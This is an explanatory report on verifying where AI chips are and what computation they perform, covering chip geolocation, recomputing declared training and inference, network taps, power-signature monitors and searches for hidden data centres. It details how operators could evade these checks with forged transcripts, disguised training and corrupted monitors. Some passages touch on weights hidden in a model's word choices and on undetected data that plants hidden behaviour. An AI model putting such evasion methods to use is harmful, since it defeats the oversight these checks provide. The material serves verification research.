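Light travels about 300,000 km a second in a vacuum and about 200,000 km a second in optical fibre. If a chip's reply reaches the verifier 10 milliseconds after the request was sent, and both signals went through fibre, the chip is at most about 1,000 km away. If the verifier cannot rule out a faster link, such as radio, the chip could be up to about 1,500 km away.

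The chip's owner can delay a reply but cannot make a signal travel faster than light. A quick reply therefore proves that the chip is near, but a slow reply could come from any distance. For example, suppose a chip is meant to be in Kuala Lumpur and the landmark is in the same city. The nearest part of mainland China is about 2,000 km away, so a reply from there would take at least 13 milliseconds.

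| Reply time | Limit in fibre | Limit at light speed | What the regulator learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 ms | 200 km | 300 km | The chip is in or near Malaysia |
| 10 ms | 1,000 km | 1,500 km | The chip is not in mainland China |
| 30 ms | 3,000 km | 4,500 km | The chip could be in either country |

Cables rarely run straight and network equipment adds delays, so the actual distance is usually well below the limit. The time the chip takes to sign also counts, and each extra millisecond adds 150 km to the limit. Using several landmarks can narrow the area, because the chip must be within the limit for each one. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, puts the accuracy at about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is usually enough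 to identify the country, but not to confirm that 30,000 chips are "all at two named sites".

The method depends on the chip's key staying secret. If somebody copied the key, a computer in Kuala Lumpur could answer in place of a chip in Shanghai. The verifier also has to trust the landmark's clock and position. A smuggler can also disconnect the chip. The regulator then learns only that the chip has stopped responding, and needs other means, such as inspections and a register of chips, to follow it up.

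In *Location Verification for AI Chips*, written in 2024 for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, Asher Brass and Onni Aarne compared ways of locating chips and judged measuring signal delay the most promising. Chipmakers could use this method purely through software. Brass and Aarne estimated that setting up and running such a system for several years would probably cost less than $1 million. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports a successful demonstration with H100 chips.

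### Nvidia's location software

Nvidia went on to develop software of this kind. The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips* describes an optional program that uses the chips' confidential computing features and measures the delay when they communicate with Nvidia's servers. Nvidia presented it as a way for customers to look after their own equipment. When Nvidia introduced the product, Fleet Intelligence, in December 2025, it confirmed that the software could show which country a chip was in, but did not say whether it would help combat smuggling.

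Fleet Intelligence became generally available in May 2026. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) explains that customers install an open-source program on their servers, which reads data about the chips and sends it to Nvidia's cloud service. Fleet Intelligence runs on Hopper, Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin chips, but includes attestation only for Blackwell and Vera Rubin.

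On 30 November 2026, Nvidia made the software compulsory for some customers, days before its chief executive was due to answer questions in Congress about how its chips had reached China. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that some AI-focused cloud companies outside the United States will have to use it to show US Commerce Department auditors which chips they have and where they are. Nvidia also promised to check customers' sites after delivery. The software already covered more than 100,000 chips, a small part of the millions Nvidia has sold.

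That number is evidence that the software works on a large scale, but not that it would catch a smuggler. TecnoAndroid notes that Nvidia did not say when the requirement would start or exactly how audits would check locations. A chip's location also does not reveal who is using it, and some Chinese companies have rented Nvidia chips in other countries instead of importing them.

### The Chip Security Act

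The Chip Security Act, introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, would make such checks a legal requirement. It is meant to stop companies from buying advanced chips legally and diverting them to China. A House committee approved the bill in March 2026, and the Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimated that administering it would cost about $12 million up to 2031.

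Besides signal timing, the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) accepts regular inspections or inventories at the buyer's site, and certificates from an American company that keeps continuous control of the chips. A timed reply limits where a chip can be, whatever its owner says, whereas a certificate is only as reliable as the company that signs it. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) reports that signal timing is considered the hardest option to evade, and that CSET also found it the cheapest.

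The bill was close to becoming law in early December 2026. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that on 3 December the last senator whose consent was needed agreed to include it in the final version of the annual defence bill. Congress still had to pass the defence bill, which it has done every year for half a century. The Commerce Department would then have to require a location or inventory check for advanced chips sent abroad. Chipmakers would also have to notify the government if they suspected that chips had reached prohibited users, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*.

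Supporters present the measure as modest. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* stresses that the bill may not be interpreted as requiring a "kill switch", a way to disable a chip remotely. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* concedes that software checks are easier to deceive than tamper-proof hardware. It still considers them a cheap deterrent, especially for large data centres, where a smuggler would have to fake the location of thousands of chips.

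In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the checks "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him "yeah, of course we can do this". Foster had nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not confirm his account. Nvidia later decided to require Fleet Intelligence, which makes it hard to maintain that the checks are infeasible, at least for cooperative customers.

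Nvidia's other objection was about trust, and its slogan was "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." It also maintained that very few chips had been diverted. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* compares the bill to the Clipper chip, a failed 1990s American plan for encryption the government could unlock. It warns that location methods are brittle and untested at scale. The comparison with Clipper is strained because signing a challenge does not give anyone access to a customer's data, although any new software on a chip can introduce flaws.

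In Dataquest's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act*, a technology trade association makes the narrower complaint that one version of the bill mentioned "workload verification methods", which might one day mean telling the US government what foreign customers run on their chips. Foster plans a stricter bill that would make advanced chips check for a licence before they operate.

Chinese authorities have treated location tracking as a security threat. In July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back doors in its H20 chips, and cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors. A Chinese buyer has reason to worry even if the denial is true, because the software reports to an American company that must obey American law.

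### Between rival states

Researchers with physical access to servers have defeated the current protections of confidential computing. Intel and AMD responded that their products are not designed to withstand such physical attacks. Schnabl and colleagues relied on encrypted memory to stop these attackers, so their guarantees are weaker than they assumed when the prover has physical possession of the machine.

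The makers' position is defensible for commercial use. A cloud customer worries mostly about remote intruders and curious employees, and a provider that broke into its own servers would risk its business. Under a treaty, the prover might be a state that owns the building and can assign hundreds of engineers to spend years breaking the hardware's protections. Harack thinks confidential computing is probably good enough for commercial models, but that it "might be foolhardy" to bet against the United States or China if either seriously tried to break it.

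The chip makers' nationality is a further difficulty. Nvidia, AMD and Intel are all American, so a Chinese verifier would have to believe that no US agency could obtain false certificates from them. An American verifier would have the same problem with chips from China's Huawei.

States could still use signed reports if neither side had unsupervised access to the hardware that produced them. Under Harack's proposal, the prover's own machines would only record commitments to their work. The checking would happen later, in a neutral data centre that both sides guard.

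## Rerunning declared work

Once a developer has committed to a record of its work, a verifier can rerun part of that work and check whether it gives the declared result. This method, called recomputation, takes far less computation than a zero-knowledge proof and does not depend on a chip keeping its key secret. But the machine doing the rerun needs the real data and weights, and the verifier has to decide how close two results must be to count as the same.

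### Snapshots and training transcripts

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a scheme of this kind for large training runs. (Chinchilla is a language model that DeepMind trained with about 6 × 10^23 FLOP.) A large model does not fit on one chip, so each chip holds a piece of the weights, called a shard. At random moments, the chip's firmware pauses the work, copies the shard to storage that the developer controls, and keeps a fingerprint of the copy in memory that only the firmware can write to. The moments are random because a developer who could predict them could swap in harmless weights just before each one.

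An inspector can learn nothing about the run from a fingerprint alone, so the developer also keeps a training transcript. The transcript contains the training data in the order of use, the settings, and a series of checkpoints (copies of all the weights, saved at intervals). When an inspector finds a fingerprint on a chip, the developer has to produce the matching shard and a transcript that leads to it. Shavit thinks it is plausible that a developer would find it very hard to construct a second believable transcript ending in exactly the same shard, but nobody has proved this.

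Rerunning a whole transcript would take as much computing power as the original training, so the verifier picks pairs of neighbouring checkpoints, loads the first, trains on the listed data, and compares the result with the second. Shavit proposes doing this in a "trusted cluster", a group of chips that both sides trust and that has no outside connection. The verifier learns whether the segments match and whether the run followed the rules, but does not see the data.

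A developer might try to pass off one long run as several short ones, like the two runs of 6 × 10^25 FLOP in the worked example. To prevent this, Shavit would require every run to start from random weights that a public procedure generates from a short seed, so that the verifier can repeat the procedure. But developers often have good reason to continue training an existing model. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) allows this if the developer also supplies a valid record for each earlier model, back to a random start. A verifier could then add up the compute used across the whole chain.

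### How many segments to rerun

If a share q of the segments is false and the verifier reruns k segments chosen at random, the probability of catching at least one false segment is

1 − (1 − q)^k.

If 1% of the segments are false and the verifier reruns 300 chosen at random, the chance of catching at least one false segment is about 95%. That chance is almost the same whether the run has 10,000 segments, of which 300 is 3%, or 100,000, of which it is 0.3%. If the developer falsified only one segment in 1,000, the verifier would have to rerun about 3,000 to have the same chance of catching one.

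For the largest run that the company declared, 6 × 10^25 FLOP, rerunning 0.3% would take about 125,000 chip-hours, or five days on a trusted cluster of 1,000 chips. The developer would have to store the checkpoints, and 100,000 of them would fill 200,000 terabytes if the model has a trillion weights at two bytes each. Saving only 1,000 checkpoints would cut that to 2,000 terabytes, but 300 segments would then make up 30% of the run.

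*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) suggests a way to ease this trade-off. The verifier names one long segment, and the developer retrains it on its own machines, saving checkpoints more often. The verifier then picks one of the resulting shorter segments, and they repeat the process until the remaining segment is short enough to rerun independently.

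### What the trials found

Jia and colleagues wanted to help the owner of a stolen model prove having trained it. They tested their method on two image classifiers, ResNet-20 and ResNet-50, each trained on 50,000 small pictures. When they reran the whole training of ResNet-20 with the same starting weights and data order, the result was 95.5% as far from the original as an independently trained model was. After a single training step, the difference was about 0.1% of the distance between independently trained models.

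Rounding makes each rerun step differ slightly from the original, and the differences accumulate over tens of thousands of steps. Software settings that remove some of the randomness reduced the final gap for ResNet-20 to 57%, but they slowed training and lowered accuracy by more than a percentage point. They did not help with ResNet-50. Rerunning short segments avoids the problem, and Jia and colleagues found that a checkpoint after each pass through the data, which many developers save anyway, was frequent enough for these models.

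They also argued that forging a record would take at least as much work as training the model. Other researchers later found ways to forge such records. A developer hiding a rule violation is also a better-equipped opponent than a model thief. Shavit points out that the developer already has the true transcript and might be willing to spend more than the training cost to hide a violation.

Choi and colleagues designed two defences against this opponent. The first calculates the starting weights and the order of the data from a fingerprint of the whole data set. Changing a single character produces a completely different order, so the developer cannot pick data afterwards to steer the weights towards a chosen result.

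The second defence relies on the fact that a language model predicts a passage unusually well just after training on it, an advantage that slowly fades. The verifier can take 1% of the passages listed for each segment and measure how well the next checkpoint predicts them, without retraining. Together, the two defences require about 1.3% of the original training compute, not counting any segments the verifier reruns.

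The main trial used a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights, trained in 18 segments on 8.8 billion tokens. The researchers simulated four ways of cheating:

| Simulated cheat | What exposed it |
|---|---|
| Joining the start of one run to the end of another | The weights jump at the join, and later checkpoints predict the earlier data no better than unseen text |
| Inventing checkpoints by blending two real ones | The invented checkpoints do not predict their own segment's data unusually well |
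| Skipping 5%, 50% or 95% of the declared data | Too many of the sampled passages look like unseen text |
| Adding undeclared data to one segment | The weights move further than usual, and a rerun gives different weights |

Secretly added data is the most worrying of these, because it could teach a model something that a rule forbids. The prediction test failed to detect it, since the verifier cannot test passages it has never seen. A few random reruns will probably catch extra data spread over much of the run, and if the developer puts a lot into one segment, the weights move unusually, which shows the verifier where to look. But both checks would miss a modest amount in a few segments, and Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot detect a small addition that plants a hidden behaviour in the model.

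The defence based on the order of data also fails for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts at a task. Those attempts do not exist before training starts, so their order cannot be fixed in advance. Developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning, so this gap is larger than it was in 2023. The trials also covered only models with up to a billion weights. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists among its unsolved problems how to keep such methods practical as training budgets grow.

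### When honest replies differ

Rerunning inference is easier, because each reply takes little compute and does not depend on months of earlier steps. But rounding still varies with the order of the additions, as in the earlier three-digit example, so two runs of the declared model on the same prompt can produce different replies. In a mixture-of-experts model, a tiny difference can also send a token through a different part of the network. A verifier therefore cannot check a reply simply by generating a new one and comparing the two texts.

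Newer checks feed the model the reply that the user received and compare the calculations at each position, so an early difference cannot affect the rest of the text. Checking is also faster than generating the reply, because the chip already has all the tokens and can process them in parallel.

TOPLOC, which Jack Min Ong and colleagues published in 2025, has the provider store a compact fingerprint of the largest intermediate values in the model's calculation. The fingerprint tolerates small rounding differences and takes 258 bytes per 32 tokens, about a thousandth of the space the full values would need. In the developers' tests, it detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision and raised no false alarms. However, a matching fingerprint shows only that the declared model processed the text, so a provider could have a cheaper model write the reply and then run it through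 the declared model to obtain the fingerprint.

Later in 2025 Adam Karvonen and colleagues published DiFR, which checks the choice of words as well. The randomness in a model's choice of words comes from a seed, a number that fixes the random sequence. If the provider uses an agreed seed, the verifier can calculate which token the model should have picked at each position and measure how far the actual choices differ. DiFR was tested on 300 tokens from an honest provider and 300 from one that had compressed the weights to four bits each, as a provider might do to save money. It ranked the compressed model as more suspicious in over 99.9% of comparisons. The provider only has to store the text and the seed. A second version, which also uses compressed intermediate values, needed only two tokens and sent 25–75% less data than earlier methods.

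In a related 2025 paper, Roy Rinberg and colleagues studied how thieves could smuggle out a model's weights by hiding them in the model's word choices. For a model with 30 billion weights, their check cut the information a thief could hide to less than 0.5% of what would be possible without it, with a false-alarm rate of 0.01%. Even that rate would produce 100 false alarms in a million checks. A verifier therefore cannot treat each mismatch as a violation, and has to test whether there are more mismatches than honest work would produce.

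*AViD Workshop 2026* reports that in May 2026 Rinberg presented a prototype for rerunning inference that deals with these differences. The workshop's summary gives no error rates or speeds. Participants also discussed how to log a model's inputs and outputs securely and completely, so that a verifier can later sample from them.

Engineers disagree about how much tolerance such checks will need. One commenter on *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute*, a working draft on the forum LessWrong, called exact replay a "stack-wide re-engineering nightmare", because a single unpredictable component anywhere in the software prevents it. The draft's author replied that widely used inference programs already give identical results under fixed conditions, and that the Chinese company DeepSeek had made its V4 model's inference code fully repeatable, regardless of how many requests a chip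 handles at once. The commenter accepted this for inference but not for training. Jia and colleagues' results support that distinction between inference and training, although DeepSeek's work shows that developers have their own reasons to make calculations repeatable.

### Recording what leaves a server

A rerun is reliable only if the record it starts from is accurate. Shavit's snapshots rely on firmware inside the chip, so the verifier has to trust the chipmaker. A network tap avoids this by recording the data entering and leaving a server. In a fibre-optic cable, for instance, a splitter can divert a little of the light to a recording device without interrupting the connection. The device hashes the traffic, signs the hashes and sends only these to the verifier, while the prover keeps the traffic itself.

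Taps have practical advantages over new security features in AI chips. They do simple work, so engineers can build them with older chip technology that both sides can inspect. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, suggests that states might design and install taps within several months of concentrated effort, whereas new chip features would take years to spread. It adds that nobody yet knows how difficult or expensive taps would be at full scale. The LessWrong draft aims for a system that costs less than 10%, and ideally less than 1%, of the hardware it monitors.

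The verifier also has to inspect the servers, and then keep watching them, to make sure that every cable goes through a tap. Even then, a tap misses work that stays inside one server, though this matters less for large training runs, which spread over many servers. Baker and colleagues list as unsolved the harder problem of establishing from the traffic between chips that a cluster ran the declared job *and nothing else*. They expect the strongest versions of the tap to need redesigned hardware around the AI chips.

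### From commitment to verdict

The recorded traffic may contain customers' messages and a company's most valuable secrets, so it cannot simply go to a rival state. Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre, which both sides would build, maintain and guard together, and where neither could read the other's data. They describe checks on the disclosed data. Shavit's trusted cluster and the LessWrong draft add the rerun itself. Put together, these proposals would work as follows for a company that claims one of its clusters did nothing in March except answer users with an approved model:

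1. **Agreement.** Both sides review the program that will do the checking. They settle how much numerical difference it will tolerate and what form its answer will take.
2. **Recording.** Throughout March, taps hash each minute of the cluster's traffic and send the signed hashes to the verifier. The company also commits to the weights and the code.
3. **Challenge.** In April the verifier picks 300 of the month's 44,640 minutes at random.
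4. **Delivery.** The company sends the traffic from those minutes, together with the weights and code, to the neutral data centre in encrypted form. The verifier can send secret tests of its own.
5. **Matching.** The neutral machines check everything the company delivered against the commitments from March.
6. **Rerun.** The machines run the recorded prompts and replies through the weights and compare the results. They also look for traffic that inference does not explain, such as updates to weights.
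7. **Verdict.** The verifier receives one answer for each minute, "consistent" or "not consistent", and nothing else.

If the cluster had secretly trained a model during 1% of those minutes, the verifier would have a 95% chance of picking at least one of them. The company would reveal at most 300 yes-or-no answers. It could refuse to deliver the data for an incriminating minute, but Shavit would treat a refusal as a sign of guilt, as financial auditors do.

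This arrangement assumes a prover who wants to cheat without getting caught. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute* notes that this prover must escape detection every time, while the verifier needs to succeed only once. The verifier's advantage shrinks if a mismatch could have an innocent cause. The draft's examples are a cosmic ray flipping a bit in memory and checking software misjudging an unusual case. Another commenter worried that repeated false alarms would teach the verifier to ignore anomalies, and that a cheat could then hide among them. The draft proposes measuring the system's ordinary faults before any agreement takes effect, and agreeing on a series of steps, each disclosing more than the last, that ends in a finding of either error or malice. Its author has not yet worked out those steps, and without them a state could dismiss a violation as a malfunction.

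### The claim about 10^26 FLOP

Rerunning works best for checking the correctness part of the company's claim, which concerns the five runs it declared. Suppose the largest took 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP instead of the declared 6 × 10^25. If the company had trained on undeclared data throughout, almost every segment would contain hidden work, and a single rerun would probably expose it. If the company had instead cut the middle out of the transcript, only one false segment would remain, at the cut. In a run with 10,000 segments, 300 random checks would find it only 3% of the time. But the weights would have changed much more in that segment than in its neighbours, so a verifier who followed Jia and colleagues' rule of rerunning the largest changes first would quickly find it.

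A secret sixth run on the company's registered chips would have no transcript to check. Shavit's snapshots could still reveal it. He considers a prover with 100,000 chips and a forbidden run of 1.27 × 10^26 FLOP, close to the limit in the example. At an H100 chip's full theoretical speed, about 4,030 chips could complete the run in a year, which is 4% of the total. If each chip takes a snapshot every ten days on average, it has a 95% chance of taking at least one in a month. Each random inspection therefore has about a 3.8% chance of finding evidence, and 60 inspections over the year give

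1 − (1 − 0.038)^60 ≈ 0.90.

In practice chips run well below their theoretical speed, so the company would have to use more of them and the inspectors would find one sooner. But the calculation assumes a run of at least twice the forbidden size, because snapshots from before the run crosses the limit do not show a violation. To catch runs that barely exceed the limit, the verifier would have to aim at half the limit and inspect about twice as many chips. Shavit also estimates that about 230 inspectors, fewer than the IAEA employed in 2021, could watch for runs of 10^25 FLOP among ten million chips worldwide. That estimate assumes that all ten million chips keep logs, and Shavit expects that some would need an exemption because they do other scientific work.

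Without snapshots, the verifier can use reruns to estimate how many chip-hours the declared work needed and how many remain unexplained. The company might hide computing time by declaring slow code and secretly running a faster version, so the verifier has to estimate how quickly competently written code could have done the same work. Baker and colleagues suggest comparing such estimates with physical measurements, such as power use. At the AViD workshop, Mauricio Baker outlined another approach, in which chips would have to prove what is in their memory or that they have erased it, so that a secret training run would have nowhere to store its weights.

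These checks cannot cover a chip that the verifier does not know about, because it has no tap, takes no snapshots for an inspector to find, and appears in no transcript. Shavit's scheme therefore depends on a register that tracks every AI chip from the factory to its owner, and he notes that companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of chips before anyone kept such a register. The LessWrong draft leaves the problem of secret data centres to others. At the speed assumed in the worked example, 7,900 unregistered chips could finish the forbidden run within the year, even if every segment of the five declared runs matched perfectly.

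## Physical observation: power, satellites and inspectors

A training run that appears in no transcript still uses electricity and gives off heat, and somebody had to buy and house the chips. Verifiers can look for these traces. Inside a known data centre, they might clamp their own meter to a power cable. To find an undeclared data centre, they might use satellite images, sales records or a tip from an employee.

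### The current of a single chip

An AI chip draws more current for some steps than for others, so a recording of its current shows a pattern that depends on the job. During training, for instance, the chip's power use regularly dips for a moment while it pauses its other calculations to update the weights, a step that inference doesn't include.

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, recorded 930 five-second traces from the power cable of one Nvidia H200 chip while it trained or ran 17 language models or did work unrelated to AI. They fitted a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples, to sort the traces into training, inference and other work. It correctly sorted 97% of test traces, which came from models not used to fit it. Disguised training was harder to detect: a classifier fitted to three disguises caught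 only 48–88% of traces with the fourth. Adding a rule that checks for a dip in the power trace raised this to at least 98%.

A classifier of this kind needs examples of forbidden work, and it may misjudge permitted work that it has never met. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested the opposite approach, a one-class model that learns only what the operator declared. It works in four steps:

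1. **Reference.** The verifier records the chip's current while it does each declared job. In the trial these were reading prompts, writing replies and standing idle.
2. **Scoring.** Software cuts the recording into five-second windows and calculates 25 features of each, which describe the shape of the signal and ignore its overall size. The model then scores any new window by how easily a few random cuts through the data separate it from the reference windows. The more easily they do, the less the window resembles declared work.
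3. **Threshold.** A second set of recordings of declared work fixes the score above which the software flags a window. Kimpson set it so that 5% of these windows would exceed it.
4. **Alarm.** The monitor scores a new window every second and raises an alarm when three out of five in a row exceed the threshold.

Kimpson used 23.4 hours of recordings from one H200. The model flagged at least 99.9% of the windows that contained prohibited training, including training disguised in five ways, although it had learned from no examples of training. On the test day, the operator hid 188 episodes of training, each lasting between five seconds and four minutes, inside declared inference. The monitor detected all of them, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds, and raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

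Classifiers fitted elsewhere did worse on the same chip. Kimpson tried two, both published by Gargiulo and Kulp, on the new recordings. One labelled all the declared prompt-reading as training. The other accepted most of the prompt-reading but missed one hidden training run entirely.

### When the reference recording is wrong

The one-class model depends on the quality of its reference recordings, which the verifier makes while the operator controls the chip. Kimpson distinguishes two ways this can go wrong. In one, the inspectors forget to record a declared job, and the monitor usually raises obvious false alarms. A monitor trained only on recordings of a chip generating replies was in alarm for 99.97% of the time the chip was idle. Such a monitor is useless, but the verifier can tell that something is wrong.

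If the operator secretly trains a model during the recording, the monitor can learn to classify training as normal. It then misses later hidden training and raises no alarm on honest work, so its results look the same as those of a working monitor at a site with no hidden training.

The verifier can test for this by having the chip run known training and checking that the monitor reacts. One silently failing monitor flagged only 0.17% of such training, whereas a sound one flagged all of it. The test has to resemble what a cheat would do, because in another case a corrupted monitor flagged more than 99% of openly run training but missed disguised training. Kimpson recommends that verifiers witness the recording of the reference and spread it over several days. With a reference taken from a few minutes of one session, the monitor wrongly flagged 29% of the same declared job on other days.

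An alarm means only that the chip did something other than its declared work. The monitor was in alarm almost all the time when the chip ran ordinary, undeclared calculations unrelated to AI. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, which starts an inquiry and may have an innocent explanation.

### From one chip to 100,000

The rate of one alarm in 8.8 hours is for a single chip. If a verifier monitored 100,000 chips separately and each produced alarms at that rate, there would be about 11,000 alarms an hour, more than any inspectorate could investigate.

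A single alarm is also a poor basis for estimating a rate. If alarms occur at random, one in 8.8 hours is compatible with anything from about 300 to 63,000 alarms an hour across 100,000 chips. The chip was idle for nearly all of that time, including when the alarm occurred. It ran declared inference for less than half an hour, during which the monitor raised no alarm, but so short a test cannot rule out a rate as high as 6.3 an hour per chip, or 630,000 an hour across 100,000 busy chips.

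The verifier might be able to count simultaneous alarms instead of treating each one separately. At the speed in the worked example, a run that reaches 10^26 FLOP within a year occupies about 7,900 chips all year. On idle chips, Kimpson's monitor spent no more than about 0.1% of the time in alarm, which would correspond to 100 out of 100,000 chips at any moment. Several thousand simultaneous alarms would therefore stand out, as long as false alarms on different chips are unrelated. A software update could break that assumption by changing the current of every chip at once.

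Nobody has tried this on a cluster. Kimpson monitored one chip with a model of 168 million weights. A company serving many models would have to declare far more kinds of work and let inspectors record them.

### One meter for a whole building

A meter on the site's main supply cable would avoid the problem of 100,000 separate monitors. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) uses a rhythm that large training runs share. About once a second, the chips switch from heavy calculation to exchanging updates, and power use falls until the next round begins. When thousands of chips do this together, the building's power use rises and falls with them.

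The rhythm drifts as chips overheat or network links clog, so a test for one fixed frequency soon loses it. Kimpson and colleagues borrowed a technique from sonar and gravitational-wave searches that finds the most likely path of a drifting frequency over a five-minute window. It needs only two power readings a second. On simulated power data, it detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs and gave false alarms in 1% of windows without such a run.

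At that rate, one meter would give about three false alarms a day. Watching for a full day before deciding cuts this to about one false alarm every 1,000 days. Over a day, the method still caught at least 87% of runs that used the most effective of eight disguises. In small-scale training, that disguise also forced the operator to use 93–267% more compute for the same result. A company that wanted the result of a normal 10^26 FLOP run would therefore need between 1.9 and 3.7 × 10^26 FLOP.

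These results come from simulations, not a real data centre. The method detects a rhythm, so other machinery with a similar cycle can trigger it. The simulated sites also made detection easier, because one job accounted for 90% of the AI equipment's peak power. A forbidden run that used only 7,900 of a site's 100,000 chips would produce a much fainter rhythm.

A power meter is less useful for measuring how much computation took place. The energy needed for one operation depends on the number format, the data and the chip's voltage, all of which the operator controls. Suppose the declared work consisted of C operations, each costing between r_low and r_high units of energy, and each hidden operation costs at least e. If the meter is perfect and other uses of power are known exactly, the energy reading cannot exclude hidden work of up to

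(r_high − r_low) × C ÷ e operations.

For example, if the declared work could plausibly have used between 100 and 130 units of energy, an operator who did it with 100 could use the other 30 for undeclared work without the total looking suspicious.

In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) measured these ranges on Nvidia A100 chips. In the worst case, a power reading could not exclude hidden work equal to 116% of what the chip could do at full speed in the declared number format. The figure can exceed 100% because the chip is faster in some other formats. This is a theoretical ceiling, but a workload they ran hid at least 41%. With the most extra information, including reruns of the declared work to measure its energy use, the ceiling fell to 5.9%.

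Even 5.9% of a large cluster's capacity is a lot of computation. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second at full speed, so 100,000 of them could perform about 3.2 × 10^27 in a year. If the A100 result also held for H100s, the hidden 5.9% would be 1.9 × 10^26 operations, nearly twice the limit in the worked example. The energy reading would rule out a forbidden run only if the cluster had fewer than about 54,000 chips.

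### What cloud providers can tell

The operator of a data centre is often not the company that uses it. According to *AI Chip Owners*, a database from the research organisation Epoch AI, most developers of frontier models do not own the chips they use. The cloud providers that rent out the chips could therefore check some claims about what their customers do.

*Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) rates workload classification, or working out what kind of job a customer is running, as "likely feasible" for large-scale training and inference. Cloud providers already collect much of the necessary data for billing and maintenance, including the number of chips, hours of use, power consumption and traffic between machines. They usually cannot tell which code or data a customer uses, because they design their services so that they can't look.

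An invoice is enough to check some claims. A customer that rented 3,000 chips for a year bought about 26 million chip-hours, which at the speed in the worked example is at most 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. The customer therefore could not have used 10^26 FLOP on those chips, but it might have rented more chips from another provider. A company could split one run among several providers so that each part stays below a reporting limit, and Ansari reports that this would be hard to detect unless providers shared information.

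If the hours of chip use would be enough for a forbidden run, the provider has to find out what the chips were doing. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used nine measurements that Nvidia chips already report, such as temperature, power and memory use. With one reading a second, their classifier distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy on nine types of chip, and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the other work. If a provider had rented out 100,000 chips for permitted jobs, that would mean about 3,000 false flags at a time, which it could check against its billing records before questioning anybody. When training was disguised in the ways that were hardest to detect, accuracy fell to between 43% and 87%.

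These built-in measurements suit a provider checking its customers, because the customers do not control the software that reports them. An inspector checking the provider could not rely on them without tamper-resistant hardware. Some providers, such as Google, also train their own models in their own data centres, and no one could rely on a provider to classify its own work.

### Sites that nobody declared

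Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide the work of a verification regime into three problems:

- **Preventing escape from the control regime:** making sure that chips at monitored sites do not break the agreement.
- **Preventing uncontrolled acquisition:** making sure that every newly made chip goes to a monitored site.
- **Detecting hidden capacity:** finding the chips that already exist somewhere else.

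They compared eight proposals for international agreements and found that most of the attention had gone to the first problem.

The other two start from a count of the world's chips. As Koopmanschap and Barten report, Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to the company that owns them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, it attributes 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to other owners, some of them small known companies and some unknown. (They describe these as numbers of chips, but Epoch AI often counts in H100-equivalents, in which one of Google's newest chips counts as about 2.3.)

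Ownership records don't necessarily show where chips are. Epoch AI has identified facilities that house only 15% of the total, or about 3 million chips. It looked for large sites that it could confirm from public documents and images, so most of the rest are probably in ordinary data centres that nobody tried to hide. A verifier would still have to account for those chips.

Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the 4.5 million chips, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. They treat this as a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster. The limit is very loose, because a million chips working together at the speed in the worked example would pass 10^26 FLOP in less than three days.

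### Satellites and cooling equipment

In 2024, *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* called AI supercomputers "highly detectable" because they fill large buildings and use as much power as tens of thousands of homes. That is true of the largest sites, but as sites get smaller, they stop being easy to detect.

Cooling equipment distinguishes a data centre in a satellite image. A site with 10,000 H100s uses about 10 megawatts (MW), nearly all of which turns into heat. Removing that heat takes rows of cooling towers or large chillers, although the building itself may cover only 2,000 square metres. Buildings that small rarely have so much cooling equipment. In the United States, 3% of commercial buildings smaller than about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones.

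A site with 1,000 chips can use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. A hundred chips fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units, and the container would not look odd from above.

The evidence for a boundary at 10 MW comes from a program that Joshua Clymer wrote in 2025 to recognise data centres in satellite images. It recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its test set and missed all four smaller ones, which used between 0.5 and 3.2 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that this is a single study. Four small sites are too few to show exactly where detection starts to fail, and intelligence agencies may do better with sharper images. The study also included only undisguised data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten do not think a verifier can rule out a deliberately hidden site with 10,000 or even 100,000 chips, although they consider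 the larger one difficult to conceal.

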